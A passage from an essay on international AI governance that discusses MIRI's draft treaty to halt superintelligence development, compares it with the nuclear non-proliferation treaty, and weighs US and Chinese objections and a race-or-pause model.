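The third premise concerns retaliation, which is a real danger, as the American threats in the shipping talks showed. But weaker states have also gained something by making demands openly. The G77 and China rejected draft terms for the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the compromise gave governments a part in choosing the panel's experts. A large group is harder to punish than a single government, and Chinese backing presumably helped.

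The fifth premise is the weakest, because concealment can defeat its own purpose. If a government fears that inspectors will steal its companies' secrets but complains only about definitions, the drafters will improve the definitions and leave the inspections as they were. Other governments that discover the pretence will have reason to doubt its reports about its chips and training runs, and an AI agreement would depend on such reports. A frightened government would do better to explain its objection privately to the chair or ask a larger group to raise it.

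Delays meant only to win better terms are the easiest to defend, but they are hard bargaining rather than informal resistance. A government that hides its wish to stop an agreement has a good defence only if the agreement would leave it worse off than no agreement and it has little hope of changing the terms openly.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

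The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week. Any group of chips more powerful than those sixteen would have cost more than $500,000 in 2025 and must be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips.

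An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first its only members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

| Decision | Role of the United States and China | Role of other members |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the agreement | They decide together | They may recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt |
| Approving training runs between the two thresholds | Inspectors from each country must agree, whoever is doing the training | None |
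| Ordering a short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Either can block it, apparently even at its own sites | They may request one but cannot block one |
| Using the information that the agreement's technical body collects | Both receive all of it | They receive what the council or the technical body shares |

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the two countries lead in AI and that fewer governments can change the rules faster. The council's members would also pay the regular budget. The draft lets the council expand and leaves states to negotiate who else joins.

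The agreement would preserve part of the existing lead. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ operations. The draft leaves them in use but restricts further training. A country whose companies own none of these models could not train its own, though it could use those with published weights. But the halt would bind American and Chinese companies too, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. The United States and China would have a more lasting political advantage, because they would decide when the halt ends and on what terms.

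In return, other members would be safer if the halt worked, and could still develop AI for specific uses such as medicine. In a separate post on countries that stay out, MIRI proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. It expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies. These offers would make joining cheaper but would not give small countries a say in the rules.

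States that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and under MIRI's proposal members would also ban imports of those states' AI services. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres.

The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. On a plain reading, a non-member that trained a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 could therefore become a target. Any use of force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the council would review it afterwards. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A member may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters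 and chipmaking equipment.

The draft strongly supports the second premise and supports the first and third to some extent, but it gives less support to quiet resistance. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country, which would give other states some leverage to demand changes openly. The Netherlands and South Korea would have the most leverage, because the chip supply chain depends on them. Poorer countries would have to bargain as a group. Hedging between the rival powers would not be a good reason to wait, since both would back the agreement. A weaker state would have good grounds to oppose the clauses on voting and force, but if it believed the danger was real, it would have much less reason to stall the halt itself.

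### The nuclear non-proliferation treaty

Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their draft on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the others from acquiring them. In return, it promises the others access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

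The NPT shows that weaker states will accept very unequal terms when they gain enough from them. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the treaty. A country that gives up the bomb gets some assurance that its neighbours have done the same, which may be worth more to it than equality with the great powers. India has openly refused to join and calls the treaty discriminatory. Because of its refusal, supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with it for decades after its 1974 nuclear test.

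But the NPT also gives weaker states a reason to distrust the great powers' promises. More than fifty years after it took effect, none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. Other governments can reasonably ask what would happen if the great powers promised to share the benefits of AI later and then failed to do so.

The comparison fails in several respects:

- **Who bears the ban.** The NPT lets five states keep what it forbids to the rest. The AI draft forbids superintelligence to everyone, including the two states that run the agreement.
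- **Who decides.** Scher and colleagues compare their council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections. That board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, has 35 members and can decide by vote. Their council would start with two members, each with a veto.
- **What members give up.** Most countries can do without nuclear weapons at little economic cost. A general-purpose AI model has uses across the whole economy, so a limit on training costs much more.
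- **How much failure it can survive.** India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea left it and did the same. The treaty survived. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built outside their agreement could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, which is why their draft treats non-members so harshly.

Inspecting AI may also differ from inspecting nuclear materials. The opinion essay *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that nuclear materials are scarce and hard to move, while inspectors of AI would need deep access to models, data and code. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that advanced chips are scarce too, so inspectors can start by counting them.

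### The American and Chinese reasons

The United States mostly states its objections in public. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, a term he uses for AI in general. He called it "almost completely good" but said people have to be careful with it.

The other main American reason is fear of falling behind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the head of OpenAI agreed. Trump rejected the idea because he thought China would benefit, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

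McBride and Thierer, who write about technology policy and do not speak for the government, give a fuller version of the argument. They expect authoritarian governments to break a treaty that the United States would keep. They also point out that countries disagree about what "safe" AI means, and that limits on AI could restrict speech that the American constitution protects. They believe other countries are already working together to hold back American AI. Like the weaker states, they suspect that the other side will use safety rules to gain an advantage.

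Researchers disagree about how quickly the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American advances closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from them, so the United States would probably lose only part of its lead. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. The first estimate concerns a slowdown and the second a pause, and even a slowly advancing rival can eventually overtake a country that has stopped.

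China objects that talk of slowing down is a way to hold China back. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, replied to the September calls by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert who is not an official, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma said that a country in the lead wants everyone else to slow down, and he doubted that any American company would do so.

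The suspicion has some basis. In his essay, Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American export controls grew partly out of "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting computing hardware. People concerned with AI safety helped to popularise the idea, and China gradually became its main target. On this account, a safety measure became a way to exclude China, so Chinese officials have reason to ask whether the next one will be used the same way.

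American officials fear that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Chinese commentators fear that it would keep China behind. Both fears make sense if each country expects the limits to bind only itself. A verified limit on both countries would address much of each objection, and the draft's council would address China's complaint about exclusion. But the halt would preserve the gap that existed when it began, which China would dislike, and would stop the United States from widening it. The US–China dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz reported in September, resembles the early transparency measures that Scher and colleagues suggest, but it sets no limits.

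Neither country's reasons would justify hiding its opposition, because both can state them safely and already do.

### Whether better terms would remove the motive

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers some theoretical support for sharing benefits. It models two states, one ahead of the other, that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A pause is more likely to be stable when both states fear a loss of control and when the winner's advantage is small. Even then, the leader may pause while the other state races, because the leader's caution gives the other state a chance to overtake.

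A simpler calculation with invented odds shows how sharing affects the state that is behind. Suppose the leader has paused. The other state has a 20% chance of building superintelligence first if it pauses too, and a 50% chance if it races. If it races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use for racing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner.

| Value to the state of losing safely | How bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is the better choice |
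|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times as bad as a safe win is good |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | Equally bad |

Sharing therefore makes a pause attractive even to a government that is less worried about catastrophe, but only if that government believes the promise. If it sees only a 60% chance that the winner will hand over a promised 0.5, the promise is worth 0.3, and the threshold goes back up to 1.8. Benefits that arrive immediately, such as chips on a member's own territory, should persuade more governments than a share of future technology.

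The paper by Roussel and colleagues is weak evidence about real governments. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. Its model describes two superpowers, so it applies to weaker states only by analogy.

Giving more states seats on the council would address the complaint about unwritten consent more directly than giving them money or chips. But if every new member got a veto, it would be harder to tighten the rules when the technology changed. One solution would be to let the United States and China adjust technical limits by themselves, but require the support of a majority of the other members to end the halt or approve an attack. Including more governments has had mixed results in existing forums. Nearly every government that voted on the UN's scientific panel supported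 it, but a place at the A Coruña meeting was not enough to get most governments there to endorse a mild closing text.

Security guarantees have failed before. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A guarantee offers little protection if the state that gives it is also the likely attacker and nobody else will enforce it. A more useful protection in an AI agreement would be a rule that no member may use force until inspectors have visited the site and a body the attacker does not control has confirmed the danger. Scher and colleagues would probably object that this could take too long in an emergency.

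These remedies would help most with states that accept the need for limits but distrust the countries setting them. If such a state received a vote, chips and protection from attack, and still kept asking for more time, it could no longer defend the delay as protection against unfair terms. The remedies would not satisfy a government that wants to protect a domestic AI company or rejects all inspections. They would also do little for the United States, which would already have a veto and mainly wants to stay ahead.
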